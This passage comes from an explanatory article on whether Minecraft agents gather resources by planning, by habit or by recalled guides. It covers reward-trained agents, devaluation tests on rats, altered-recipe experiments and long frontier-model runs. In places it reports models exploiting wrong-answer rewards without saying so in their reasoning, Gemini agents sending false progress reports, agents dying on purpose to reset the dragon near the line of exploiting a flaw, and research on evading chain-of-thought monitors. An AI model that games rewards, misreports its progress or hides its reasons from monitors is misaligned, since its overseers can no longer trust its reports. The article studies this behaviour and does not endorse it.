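| Random targets, no bonus | 17 |
| Random targets, bonus for all items | 43 |
| Random targets, bonus only for unlearned items | About 70 |
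| Curriculum, bonus only for unlearned items | 82 |

The increase from 43 to about 70 fits the idea that bonuses for collecting easy items had distracted the agent. However, when the researchers limited the bonus to unlearned items, they also made it ten times larger, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. They ran each method only once because each run took 21 days on 32 GPUs, and they describe the project as partial work.

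Simon Says agents are more flexible than VPT after its reward training because they pursue a different item when given a different target, without retraining. The curriculum or a person chooses the item, but the policy has to choose every step toward it. If the target is an iron shovel, nothing tells the agent to get wood first. It could learn to do so by working out what the shovel requires or by learning a separate routine for each target, and the number of items it learned doesn't show which it did.

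### Dreamer 4's practice in recorded worlds

In 2025, Dreamer 4 got diamonds without playing the game at all during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, used 2,541 hours of the play that Baker and colleagues had recorded. The agent learned in three stages:

1. **Learning the game.** A world model learned to predict the next images from the previous ones and the player's actions.
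2. **Copying players.** The researchers marked where the players had completed any of 20 small tasks, such as mining a log or crafting sticks. The agent learned to imitate the players on each task and to predict when a task would earn a reward.
3. **Practising in imagination.** Starting from moments in the recordings, the agent played on inside the world model. Training strengthened actions that led to more predicted reward than expected, while keeping the policy close to what it had learned by imitation.

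The world model is accurate enough for people to play in. Human players tried 16 activities inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and could complete 14. But items in the imagined inventory were sometimes unclear or changed over time, which presumably makes it hard for an agent to learn there how many planks are enough. The model also bases its predictions on only the previous 9.6 seconds.

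For the diamond test, Dreamer 4's designers gave it a list of what to gather, so it doesn't have to choose. The list starts with ten logs and twenty planks, then gives a number for each of the crafting tables, sticks, pickaxes, furnace and iron in order, and ends with unlimited diamonds. It includes exactly the eleven cobblestone and three iron ore that the recipes need, but more wood than they need. The agent has to make three crafting tables, presumably so that it doesn't have to carry one or go back for it. Even so, the crafting uses only 21 planks, which six logs would provide, so the designers left a safety margin of four logs.

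The table shows how much the list matters. It gives the percentage of 1,000 hour-long episodes in which each version obtained a given item. All three versions use what the world model learned from the recordings.

| Version | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation without a list | 38.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Imitation with the list | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Imitation and imagined practice, with the list | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

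In Dreamer 4, the designers' list of required items raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from almost nothing to 16.9%, and reward training in imagination added another 12 percentage points. The agent needed this training to get diamonds, but still succeeded in only 0.7% of episodes. The training also reduced the average time to an iron pickaxe in successful episodes from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. The designers had already worked out which items the agent needed, so reward training mainly improves how it gets each one.

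### Language models that direct trained controllers

A language model could write Dreamer 4's task list. Hafner and colleagues gave the agent a simple code for each of the 20 tasks, but they note that it could easily take text instead. The result would be a mixed system in which the language model plans what to gather and a controller trained on reward carries out each step.

MineEvolve has a similar division, with its language model choosing the items and amounts and STEVE-1 handling the movements.

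A controller's learned behavior can override an instruction. Baker and colleagues tested this in an early experiment with a version of VPT trained on video captions. The caption "I'm going to collect seeds" did make the agent collect more seeds. But when it had the materials for a stone pickaxe and the researchers asked for a wooden one, it often made the stone pickaxe anyway, which they attribute to what human players usually craft at that point. So an observer can predict from a language model's plan which item it will request, but also has to check whether the controller follows the plan.

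Reward can also train the part of a system that chooses the items. Xu and colleagues used reward to train three small language models, Logger, Miner and Smith, so the instructions these models write for their controller may be partly learned habit.

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a general Google DeepMind agent for virtual worlds that combines the planner and the controller. The agent is built on Gemini, the company's language model. It reasons about a user's goal, chooses its own actions, and improves through its own play. Gemini also proposes practice tasks and scores the agent's attempts.

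| System | What chooses the items | Where that choice comes from |
|---|---|---|
| VPT after reward training | The policy | Human videos, then reward |
| DreamerV3 | The policy | Reward |
| Simon Says agent | The curriculum sets the target, the policy chooses the materials | Success rates and reward |
| Dreamer 4 | A fixed list | The designers |
| MineEvolve | The language model | Its training and notes from play |
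| Logger, Miner and Smith | The three language models | Their original training, then reward |
| SIMA 2 | The language model, following a user's goal | Its original training, then its own play |

In MineEvolve, a researcher could replace the controller and see whether the agent still plans to gather the same materials. SIMA 2 has no such clean separation, because one model both reasons and acts. If it wrote that it needed wood for a table and then chopped a tree, the written reasoning might have caused the chopping. Training may also have already made chopping likely, so that the model would have done it after writing something different or nothing at all.

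## How to tell a plan from a habit or a recollection

Psychologists have long tried to tell planned actions from habitual ones in rats, which can't explain their reasons. A hungry rat may press a lever because it expects food and wants it, or because food followed its earlier presses. In the early 1980s, researchers distinguished between these explanations by making the food worthless to the rat. The same method could work in Minecraft.

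### Rats that went off their food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats two kinds of food pellet. One kind arrived when a rat pressed a lever, and the other arrived whatever the rat did. They then removed the lever and made each rat averse to one kind of pellet by injecting the rat with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after it ate that kind. For some rats this was the lever's food, and for others the free food. Finally, they put the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

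Rats that had come to dislike the lever's food pressed less than rats that had come to dislike the free food. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone doesn't explain the difference. The rats couldn't have learned during the test that the lever now gave bad food, because it gave none. They must have combined two facts they had learned separately: which food the lever gave, and that this food was now bad. This procedure is called the *devaluation test*.

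Adams (1982) found that rats trained with 100 rewarded presses pressed less after the reward was devalued, while rats trained with 500 kept pressing. The same action can therefore begin as a plan and become a habit with practice.

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed an explanation in *Uncertainty-Based Competition Between Prefrontal and Dorsolateral Striatal Systems for Behavioral Control*. They describe two controllers in the brain. One evaluates an action by predicting its likely consequences. If pressing the lever produces food with probability p, and the food is currently worth v to the rat, this controller calculates the value of pressing as p × v. When the food becomes disgusting, v falls, and so does the value of pressing.

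The other controller stores a single number Q for the action and adjusts it after each press:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q),

where r is the reward that followed and α, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of learning. Q contains no record of which food the lever gave, so it stays high after the food goes bad. With α = 0.1, Q would still be at 35% of its old value after ten presses without food.

In this account, the brain follows whichever controller is less uncertain. Looking ahead makes good use of limited experience, but its estimates get less reliable as the chain of steps gets longer. The stored number takes many trials to become accurate, but then takes little computation to use. Habits should therefore be strongest for well-practised actions many steps before the reward. Chopping the first tree in Minecraft is one such action. Artificial agents may not divide control this way, but the opening minutes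 of a run are a sensible place to look for habits.

### A diamond pickaxe in the chest

Suppose an agent must get a diamond pickaxe and finds one in a chest beside its starting point. It no longer needs wood, stone or iron for its goal, although it still has the skills and opportunity to gather them.

- **A planner** takes the pickaxe and stops.
- **A habitual gatherer** goes to the nearest tree, then digs for stone, and may leave the pickaxe in the chest.
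- **A mixed agent** does some of each. Its language model might write that the task is finished while its controller keeps hitting a tree. A single network might take the pickaxe when it starts in a desert but chop first when it starts in a forest.

A researcher would need a comparison, because any chest might distract an agent from chopping. Putting a diamond sword in the chest would provide one, since a sword brings the agent no closer to a pickaxe. The result could then be a single number:

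sensitivity = 1 − (logs taken with the pickaxe in the chest ÷ logs taken with the sword in the chest).

An agent scores 1 if it takes four logs in the sword condition and none in the pickaxe condition, and 0 if it takes four in both.

The instruction must be to *get* a pickaxe, because an agent told to *make* one has good reason to ignore the chest. The agent must also have seen what the chest contains. The harness shouldn't report that the task is complete, just as the rats got no food during their test.

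A second test is to change a recipe. If a crafting table took four logs instead of four planks, a player making a diamond pickaxe would need six logs instead of three, not counting fuel. A planner that knows the new recipe should collect at least six before it starts crafting.

A third test makes one resource useless before the agent reaches its goal. For example, researchers could stop coal from burning and remove the recipe for torches. The agent still has to gather wood, stone and iron, so it can't pass by gathering nothing. A planner that knows about the change should leave coal alone. VPT, which earned points for coal and torches that it rarely used, would probably keep mining coal.

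### Experiments with altered recipes

Two published experiments changed Minecraft's recipes and did not give the agents the new ones, so they tested whether agents could discover the rules as well as plan with them.

Yu and Lu (2024) compared Voyager with ADAM, an agent that works out recipes by experiment. ADAM chooses among 41 ready-made actions labelled with letters instead of names. It tries an action several times in fresh copies of the game and uses GPT-4-turbo to guess from the results which items the action requires. It then removes the suspected items one at a time and keeps only those the action fails without, so the recipe for planks keeps the log but drops the crafting table.

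The table shows the average number of steps each agent took with normal and altered recipes. The agents succeeded in all three trials unless the table shows fewer successes.

| Item | Voyager, normal | Voyager, altered | ADAM, normal | ADAM, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden tool | 8 | 95 (2 of 3) | 23 | 28 |
| Stone tool | 10 | 152 (2 of 3) | 33 | 52 |
| Iron tool | 27 | Never | 53 | 94 |
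| Diamond | 113 (2 of 3) | Never | 68 | 109 (2 of 3) |

Voyager's collapse is weaker evidence that it had been relying on memorized recipes than it looks. Yu and Lu left its error messages unchanged, so Voyager kept receiving advice based on the old recipes. A careful planner that trusted those messages would have struggled too. ADAM could also start each experiment with any item it had already seen, which makes testing much easier.

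Another of their experiments gives better evidence about recall. They swapped the language model inside ADAM and counted how often, out of 35 attempts, the agent correctly identified an action's requirements.

| Model | Normal recipes | Altered recipes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 35 | 35 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 34 | 32 |
| Llama 2 70B | 23 | 16 |
| Llama 2 70B, trained on Minecraft recipes | 27 | 15 |

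Training Llama 2 on recipes helped only in the game where those recipes were true. GPT-4-turbo did equally well in both games, so it can infer an unfamiliar recipe when someone else has set up the experiment and presented the results.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) set a harder problem in *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*. They used a text version of the game in which the controller never fails, and altered the required ingredients, the required actions (mine, craft or smelt), or both. The agent used a small language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and was told only whether each attempt had succeeded. The score is the share of 67 goal items whose recipes the agent had right after 3,000 steps.

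When an ordinary program revised the agent's beliefs about recipes, the score was 0.97 whether or not the game had been altered. When the language model revised them, the score was 0.57 in the normal game and 0.30 with the most heavily altered ingredients. Without revision, the scores were 0.53 and 0.13. Lee and colleagues conclude that self-correction is ineffective. This is a little harsh for altered ingredients, where self-correction more than doubled the score, but it did not help with altered actions. A larger model would presumably do better.

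Their program also shows how planning can produce a surplus. Each time it revises a recipe, it raises the quantities it tries. After more than three revisions, it has the agent collect eight of every item that has been useful in any recipe so far. The agent gathers widely because the required items are still unknown, though someone watching might mistake this for a habit of hoarding.

### Plans inside a reward-trained network

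Reward can train a network to plan, which makes it difficult to contrast planners with reward-trained agents. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found this in a network trained on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid, and a bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network had no separate model of the game to search through. The paper counts an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and lets them influence what it does.

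To look for plans, the researchers trained *probes*, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. For each square of the grid, one probe used 32 numbers from the network to predict which way the agent would next push a box off that square, if at all. Another predicted the agent's own movements. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps, the predictions improved over those steps, which suggests that the network was refining a plan.

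They then tested whether the plans controlled behaviour, using levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's activity for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. Doing this in the network's last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6%. With random patterns of similar strength, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%.

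In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network. The network stores paths of future pushes as activity at particular squares, and extends them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, so the network can switch to another route.

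These networks always had the same goal, though, and planned only how to reach it. An agent can plan a route to a tree even if it seeks the tree only out of habit. The agent that collected useless keys in Langosco and colleagues' maze may have planned its routes to them.

The devaluation test can deal with this if it makes the resource worthless, not just harder to reach. If an agent ignores a tree because it already has a pickaxe, its gathering depends on its goal, however it was trained. Walking around a new wall to reach the tree shows only that the agent can find a path. Bush and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment, and Minecraft is much larger than an 8 × 8 grid.

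### Written reasons that don't drive the action

Language models have the opposite problem, in that their plans are easy to read but may not produce their actions. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

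They also trained models in environments where an incorrect answer could earn the full reward. The models learned to exploit this on almost every question, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it in their written reasoning less than 2% of the time. A language-model agent that gathers resources out of habit might similarly write a sensible reason each time without mentioning the habit.

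More reasoning doesn't necessarily produce better play, either. *MineExplorer* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested two sizes of the Qwen-3-VL model on Minecraft tasks, each in an ordinary version and a "thinking" version that reasons at greater length. The ordinary versions completed 10.1% and 10.6% of the tasks, and the thinking versions 9.5% and 8.1%. This doesn't show that the reasoning was unfaithful, since a faithful plan can still be bad or out of date by the time the agent acts.

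*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reasoning that a model adds to an answer it could have given anyway from reasoning it needs to reach the answer. When models needed the reasoning, they had difficulty keeping their real reasons out of the text, which is somewhat reassuring. A model is more likely to need written steps to work out how many logs an unfamiliar recipe requires than to recall that pickaxes require wood.

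Researchers can also edit the plan, much as Bush and colleagues altered the network's internal one. If a model writes that it will chop the oak on the left, they can change this to an equally near oak on the right before it acts. If it goes right, the text is influencing its behaviour. Changing an arbitrary detail works best, because a model might ignore an absurd change, such as 300 logs for a pickaxe, only because it noticed the mistake. The test would be most useful for agents such as SIMA 2, where nothing forces the actions to follow the text.

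The chest test avoids the problem because it depends only on what the agent gathers.

### Recipes from guides and routes from players

Even a plan that determines an agent's actions may be recalled or copied. Language models are trained on text that includes Minecraft guides, and VPT learned to gather resources by imitating skilled players. An agent could follow the standard route to a diamond without working out why any step is necessary.

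Some recall is part of planning. A person who remembers that a furnace takes eight cobblestone and works out how much more to mine is still planning. *Recollection* is a separate explanation only when the agent recalls the whole list of materials and doesn't adjust it to its situation.

The early language-model agents recalled Minecraft's recipes unreliably. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) tested Codex, the model DEPS used, on these recipes. Codex named the right ingredients for 66% of all items, and the right ingredients and quantities for 55%. For the more familiar items in the tool tree, the figures were 81% and 69%.

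MineExplorer is designed to reduce the role of memory. Ju and colleagues began with 3,382 small Minecraft tasks and used Claude Opus 4.6 to remove those that depend on knowledge specific to the game, which left 1,497. They then combined up to four of these into longer tasks whose instructions leave out necessary steps. For example, the agent may have to mine a block without being told to prepare a tool. After people checked the combined tasks, 813 remained. The agents saw screen images and had three minutes for each task.

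The table shows the percentage of tasks that three of the models completed.

| Model | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.7 | 32.7 | 20.7 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74.2 | 28.7 | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4 | 10.2 | 8.3 | 2.6 |

Some decline is inevitable when an agent has to succeed several times in a row. If Claude Opus 4.6 had an independent 77.7% chance of success at each step, it would complete 60% of the two-step tasks and 36% of the four-step tasks. It did much worse, so combining steps adds difficulty beyond that of the individual steps.

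That difficulty may come from something other than working out what is missing. When people reviewed Claude's failures, navigation was the most common cause, and misidentifying the goal accounted for only about 10%. The three-minute limit also makes longer tasks harder. Filtering out Minecraft knowledge doesn't filter out all recall, because a model can still draw on everyday knowledge, such as that digging calls for a tool.

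SciCrafter tests whether agents can discover rules for themselves. In *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models build circuits from redstone, a mineral whose dust carries signals like electrical wire. The circuits had to light a number of lamps at once or in a given order. Four lamps may need only simple wiring. But bigger circuits are harder because a signal dies out after 15 blocks, and the device that restores it also delays it and works in only one direction.

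The 25 tasks covered five types and five levels of difficulty. The models ran in Claude Code, a general harness for programming, and could test each circuit up to 50 times. Zhou and colleagues then added two kinds of help. Hints named a topic to investigate, such as the direction of signal flow, without giving the answer. A "scientist" agent ran controlled experiments and recorded its findings in a shared notebook. The table shows average success over eight runs.

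| Model | No help (%) | Hints (%) | Hints and scientist (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.0 | 52.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5 | 51.0 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.0 | 46.0 | 59.0 |

Hints doubled the success rate, so the models could often find or apply a rule once they knew which one to investigate. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that frontier models have trouble noticing what they don't know. That may be right, but a hint can also help a model recall a rule it has already learned. The redstone rules were the game's normal ones, which players have documented, and the scientist agent could consult a basic Minecraft wiki. The researchers plan to randomise the rules. SciCrafter is about building circuits, so it bears on gathering only indirectly. An agent that doesn't notice a gap in its knowledge may confidently gather materials for the wrong recipe.

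Both benchmarks tested models older than GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5, which did well in Su and colleagues' diamond tests. More recent work outside Minecraft suggests that strong models still rely on what is familiar. *SciGame* (2026) asked nine language models to discover scientific laws from four observations. On its Historical tasks, they succeeded 58.6% of the time on average with the original laws and never with altered ones. On its Temporal tasks, success fell from 21.3% with the original laws to 8.9% with altered ones. Letting GPT-6-Astra choose its own observations raised its score on the altered Temporal laws from 9.7% to 16.7%.

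The paper attributes the fall to familiar laws getting in the way of accepting new ones. However, four observations often weren't enough to determine an altered law, so a lack of data may explain part of the fall. Altered Minecraft recipes would be a cleaner test because researchers can tell the agent what they are. An agent that reads the new recipe and still gathers materials for the old one has had all the information it needs.

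### Behaviour that would support each explanation

The three explanations make different predictions if researchers run several of these tests on the same agent.

| Test | Planning | Habit | Recollection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chest contains the goal item | Takes it and leaves the trees alone | Chops as usual | May begin the standard route anyway |
| The agent learns of a new recipe | Gathers the new amounts from the start | Gathers the old amounts | May repeat the new recipe correctly, then follow the old list |
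| The recipe changes without warning | Gathers the old amounts, then adjusts after a failure | Gathers the old amounts despite failures | Keeps returning to the familiar recipe |
| Coal becomes useless, and the agent knows | Leaves it | Mines it if training rewarded it | Mines it if guides recommend it |
| A researcher edits an arbitrary detail of the written plan | Follows the edit | Ignores it | Drifts back to the standard route |

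Habit and recollection are the hardest to separate, because both can make an agent carry on as if nothing had changed. Renaming the items would help. Suppose a log becomes a "dax" and a crafting table a "wug", but everything looks the same on the screen and the agent gets a full list of recipes under the new names. A planner can work from the list. An agent that relies on remembered guides loses the words that would help it recall them. An agent that hits tree trunks out of habit should keep doing so, provided it acts on the image and not on the names.

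The amounts an agent gathers can also be evidence. Habitual amounts may match the training task, such as Treechop's 64 logs, and recalled amounts may match a guide or a worked example. An agent may also pass one test and fail another, for instance by working out the right amount of iron after chopping a tree it didn't need. It is then more useful to explain the gathering of each resource separately than to give the whole agent one label.

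## What frontier models gathered when left to play for hours

In September and October 2026, several groups let frontier models play Minecraft for hours or days with a broad goal. Nobody designed these runs to separate planning from habit, but parts of them resemble tests that would. One team of agents kept running after it had reached its goal, another agent lost the stock it had saved, and a colony played under rules where dying carried little penalty.

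| Organiser | Agents | How they acted | Goal | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Four, on Gemini 4 Argon | Their own programs, through Mineflayer | Defeat the Ender Dragon | 27 h 14 min |
| AI Bengineering | One, on Claude Opus 5 | 37 ready-made tools | Defeat the Ender Dragon | 3 h 56 min |
| Vals AI | One, on GPT-6 Astra | The screen and computer controls | Get as far as possible in the game | 141 h |
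| Y Combinator Labs and Olam Labs | Fifty, on GPT-6.1 Sol | Programs, through Mineflayer | Build a thriving civilisation | 3 h |

The DeepMind team played on Easy difficulty and the Claude agent on Normal. Press accounts of the other two runs omit the difficulty and the exact wording of the instruction Vals AI gave its agent.

### What the Gemini agents gathered

Faldor and colleagues put their four agents in a newly generated survival world and gave them one paragraph about the game. It made defeating the dragon the only criterion, allowed any means within the rules of survival mode, and let the agents decide how to share the work. They had no curriculum, supplied skills or route. Their general instructions, the same for any environment, told them to check the result of each action, build reusable tools, record lessons in a shared memory and report honestly. They could also talk to each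 other in the game's chat.

Ten minutes into the run, an agent named janesick proposed a division of labour. Within a minute, auratian replied with a different plan. The team soon settled into roles, and it lit a portal to the Nether after 1 hour and 42 minutes. The table lists the main things the agents gathered. The uses in the last column follow from the game's rules, not from anything the agents wrote.

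| Material | Who got it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Food, beds, flint | gyldenia | Healing, a place to reappear after death, lighting the portal |
| Iron | janesick | Tools and buckets |
| Diamonds | bulicame | A pickaxe that can mine obsidian |
| Lava | auratian | Becomes obsidian when water reaches it |
| Ender pearls | gyldenia, auratian and bulicame | One for each Eye of Ender |
| Blaze powder | janesick | One for each Eye of Ender |
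| Dirt | Several agents | Climbing to the crystals that heal the dragon |

Almost every item in the table is part of the standard route to the dragon, so an agent would have gathered it whether it was planning or reciting a guide. The amounts are more informative, and the paper gives two of them.

The first is the number of pearls. An Enderman teleports toward a player who looks at it, but it is nearly three blocks tall and can't fit under a ceiling two blocks high. Three of the agents built low shelters in a Nether forest and waited inside for the Endermen. After five and a half hours, the team's shared chest held 15 pearls. The portal to the End takes twelve eyes, so the team had three more pearls than it needed for the portal. A small reserve is sensible because players have to throw eyes to find the stronghold, and some break.

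The second amount is the twelve blaze powder that janesick was carrying when it burned to death, exactly enough for twelve eyes. Because of losses like this one, the team took more than six hours to get powder back to the Overworld, where players start. A fireball from a Ghast, a flying monster, also destroyed a pile of dropped items. auratian then posted a rule for the team, and two minutes later janesick posted the cause of the loss and a fix.

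Both amounts are close to what the recipes require, as one would expect of planned gathering, but each was counted at a single moment. Faldor and colleagues don't report how many pearls, logs, stones or ingots the team collected in total, so we can't tell from their paper whether the agents gathered much more of these than they needed.

### Twelve eyes in the water

To find the stronghold, janesick threw two eyes from different places, recorded each flight every 50 milliseconds, and calculated where the two lines crossed. That point was 43 metres from the portal room and 1.3 kilometres from the team's village.

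The team then had to carry the eyes there. auratian drowned while carrying all twelve, eight metres from bulicame. auratian and janesick sent bulicame the exact spot and the minute when the eyes would vanish, and bulicame picked them up two and a half minutes before then. The team lit the End portal 13 hours and 17 minutes into the run.

Faldor and colleagues list this kind of rescue under "Looking out for each other", but the goal explains it without any concern for a teammate. If the 15 pearls were the team's whole supply, it had at most three left after making the eyes, so replacing the twelve eyes would have taken at least nine more pearls and twelve more powder. The first batch had taken hours, while bulicame only had to walk a few metres.

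### Helpers and false reports

The agents carried 146 pieces of code and data over from one program to the next, including the 42 helper functions. One helper kept a player afloat, and others walked for a set time or counted items. Nineteen minutes into the run, gyldenia warned the team about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting command. A helper with the fix appears in 655 programs, nearly a quarter of the total, and all four agents used it. A counter that stops leftover code after a program times out appears in more than half of the programs.

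The helpers that the DeepMind paper describes mostly deal with movement, crafting and bookkeeping. Programs in Voyager's skill library could include a fixed amount to gather, such as eight cobblestone, but with these helpers the agent decides each time how much to collect. Counting items first makes it easier to collect only what is missing.

Some of the agents' messages about their progress were false. janesick burned to death carrying twelve blaze powder, and one second later reported that it was coming back with them. gyldenia pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. In another case, one of auratian's programs announced a success that hadn't happened, because auratian had written the message in advance and the program sent it without checking the result. auratian corrected the message two minutes later, attributing it to "an unguarded script branch". janesick's mistake probably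 had a similar cause. Anyone studying why these agents gathered things should therefore rely on the server's records and the inventories, and use the chat only as a guide to what an agent intended.

### Dying by accident and on purpose

The players died 605 times, so each died about once every 11 minutes on average. These deaths made it harder to defeat the dragon, because a player who dies drops everything. Faldor and colleagues attribute most of the deaths to monsters, and the dragon alone accounted for 69. The interface explains some of the deaths, because each player had a program running only about 40% of the time. For much of the rest, the model was reading results, thinking or writing the next program while monsters could still attack.

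Other deaths were deliberate. The dragon sometimes got stuck, and the agents found that they could reset it by all leaving the End, which made the game unload that world. The quickest way out was to jump into the void around the island, die, and respawn at a bed in the Overworld. Seventeen and a half hours into the run, all four agents did this within six minutes.

The goal explains these jumps well. Anything a player drops in the void is lost, so an agent that simply tended to keep its possessions would have had a reason not to jump. Faldor and colleagues don't say what the four were carrying, though, and it may have been little. Writers on AI safety often cite survival as an example of an instrumental goal that very different agents would share. In this game a dead player comes back at once, and the agents gave up survival when dying was more useful.

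The agents also had instructions not to exploit flaws in the environment, and resetting a stuck dragon is fairly close to doing that. The paper notes that human players also use the void as a shortcut. A fifth agent, the Observer, watched the run for cheating and flagged none. It ran on the same model as the players, so it may have applied the same standard for what counts as cheating. The researchers also reviewed a sample of the logs by hand.

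### Recalling the route and carrying dirt

Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini 4 Argon knew a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer from its training, so the sequence from wood to the End portal could be largely recall. Each agent also had a web search tool. None of the programs that the agents ran in the game contacted a website, and neither their chat nor the Observer's report mentions a web source, but this doesn't completely rule out a search outside the game.

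The dragon fight looks less like the agents were reciting a guide. Players commonly destroy the healing crystals before they attack the dragon, and a model that knows the game well has presumably read this many times. But the team had been fighting for more than seven hours when auratian pointed out that the crystals kept restoring the dragon to full health. The agents seem to have known about the crystals but not applied that knowledge until their attempts kept failing.

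auratian also worked out how to reach the crystals, which sit on top of tall obsidian pillars. A player could stack dirt to climb beside a pillar, punch the crystal, and dig back down by hand. This didn't require a pickaxe, which is convenient for agents that keep dying and losing their tools. The End has no dirt of its own, so the team must have brought it from elsewhere. Over the next 4 hours and 40 minutes, the agents destroyed all ten crystals. The dragon died 39 minutes after the last one fell.

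Dirt has little value to most players, and neither the MineRL contest nor VPT's training rewarded collecting it. The agents gathered it to deal with a particular obstacle, which makes it perhaps the best example of planned acquisition in the run. But human players often climb on stacked dirt, so the agents may have recalled part of the solution.

Mineflayer also helped the agents fight the dragon. Besides showing them blocks hidden behind rock, it gave them the dragon's internal state, including a number identifying its current phase of behaviour. An agent could tell from this number that the dragon was stuck, and a human observer might mistake that for unusual insight.

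### The day after the win

The day after the dragon died is the most interesting period for judging whether the agents gathered out of habit. They had met their only criterion, so they no longer needed diamonds, pearls or iron for it. Agents that gathered only to carry out a plan should have stopped, while agents with a habit of gathering might have carried on.

Faldor and colleagues say very little about the "day of activity after the win". They count 2,839 programs in the whole session, which leaves 56 after the win. The team had been writing about 102 programs an hour before the win, so 56 is roughly half an hour's work at that pace. This is consistent with the agents having largely stopped because they had finished.

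The drop may also have occurred because the harness prompted the agents less often once they reported success. The 56 programs might still include a good deal of gathering, since one program can mine for minutes at a time. The paper doesn't describe what the programs contain, but the researchers recorded all of them and could check.

At introductory prices, the four players' work up to the win cost about $520, and the whole session cost about $810. The other $290 covers both the Observer for the entire session and everything the players did after the win, so the costs don't settle the question either.

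A picture of the End after the win shows the dragon egg still on the exit portal. The egg appears only once in each world, and many human players take it as a trophy. That the agents had left it there is a small clue that they wanted items only for the dragon fight, but the picture may have been taken just minutes after the win.

### Two other dragon kills

Two earlier community projects also defeated the dragon. DeepMind's paper claims only that, to its researchers' knowledge, its run was the first autonomous completion of Minecraft by AI agents using the standard Mineflayer library, without a world scouted in advance or game-specific tools written by people.

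AI Bengineering's run, which the paper dates to 15 September, used a single agent on Claude Opus 5. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*, the agent killed the dragon after 3 hours and 56 minutes and 388 tool calls. It played on a harder difficulty than the Gemini team and died only once. The run cost about $93 and had no human input after the prompt.

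These results don't show that Claude is a much better planner than Gemini, because the agents had different tools. The Claude agent had 37 high-level tools made for Minecraft, while the Gemini agents had to write and debug everything beyond Mineflayer's basic commands. More than a fifth of the Gemini agents' programs ended in an error. GITM gained a similar advantage over DEPS from hand-written scripts. Each project also reports one successful run, which shows that its setup can work but not how often. Faldor and colleagues say that theirs was the first run they launched.

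The Claude agent died only once, which suggests that many of the Gemini team's deaths came from its interface. An agent with reliable tools can reach the dragon without replacing its equipment hundreds of times. The two agents could therefore gather vastly different amounts even if both models reasoned about the goal in the same way.

In the other project, Malde combined GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a model that chooses actions. Faldor and colleagues describe this as a planner paired with an action-selection model, the same division of labour as in DEPS and JARVIS-1. The agent played a fixed world popular for speedruns, on Peaceful difficulty. Most monsters, including blazes and Endermen, don't appear on Peaceful, so the agent presumably didn't collect blaze rods and ender pearls in the usual way. It also had little need for armour or food. A good planner would skip whatever the world made unnecessary,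 but because the world was fixed, the designers could also have prepared the route in advance.

### A lost chest and hours of potatoes

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, let GPT-6 Astra play for 141 hours while thousands of people watched on Twitch. The agent controlled the game through the computer's interface, according to Infobae. It had to recognise trees, animals and monsters on the screen.

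For a long time, Astra gathered what a player heading for the dragon would need. Beebom's *GPT-6 Astra Spent Hours Farming Potatoes in Minecraft* (2026) reports that the agent built a semi-automatic farm for killing blazes and collected six blaze rods. Each rod makes two units of powder, so six were exactly enough for twelve eyes of ender. Astra then found a forest with Endermen and got three pearls, but it still needed nine more.

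Astra stored its most valuable items in a chest near its bed. A creeper, a monster that explodes next to players, then destroyed both the chest and the bed. Astra lost the items and the place where it would reappear after death. It mostly farmed potatoes for the next several hours.

Beebom quotes a note in which Astra told itself always to carry critical items "with keepInventory" and never to leave them in an unguarded chest again. The keepInventory setting lets players keep their possessions when they die. If it was on, as the note suggests, Astra's items were safer in its inventory than in the chest, where they could be blown up.

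Players are usually advised to keep valuables in a chest because, under the normal rules, dying empties the inventory. Astra may have followed that advice without adjusting it to this world, in which case the chest is an example of recall rather than planning. It could also have run out of inventory slots, or learned of the setting only later. After the loss, it had the right rule written in its note.

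Farming potatoes has some connection to the goal, because a player who has lost equipment needs food to heal before going back to the Nether, and a potato field is a safe, renewable supply. But four baked potatoes fill an empty hunger bar, so a single stack of 64 lasts a long time. To resume its progress, Astra also needed new equipment, a bed, and another trip to the blazes and Endermen. Several hours of farming is hard to justify by the need for food, unless the harvests were very poor.

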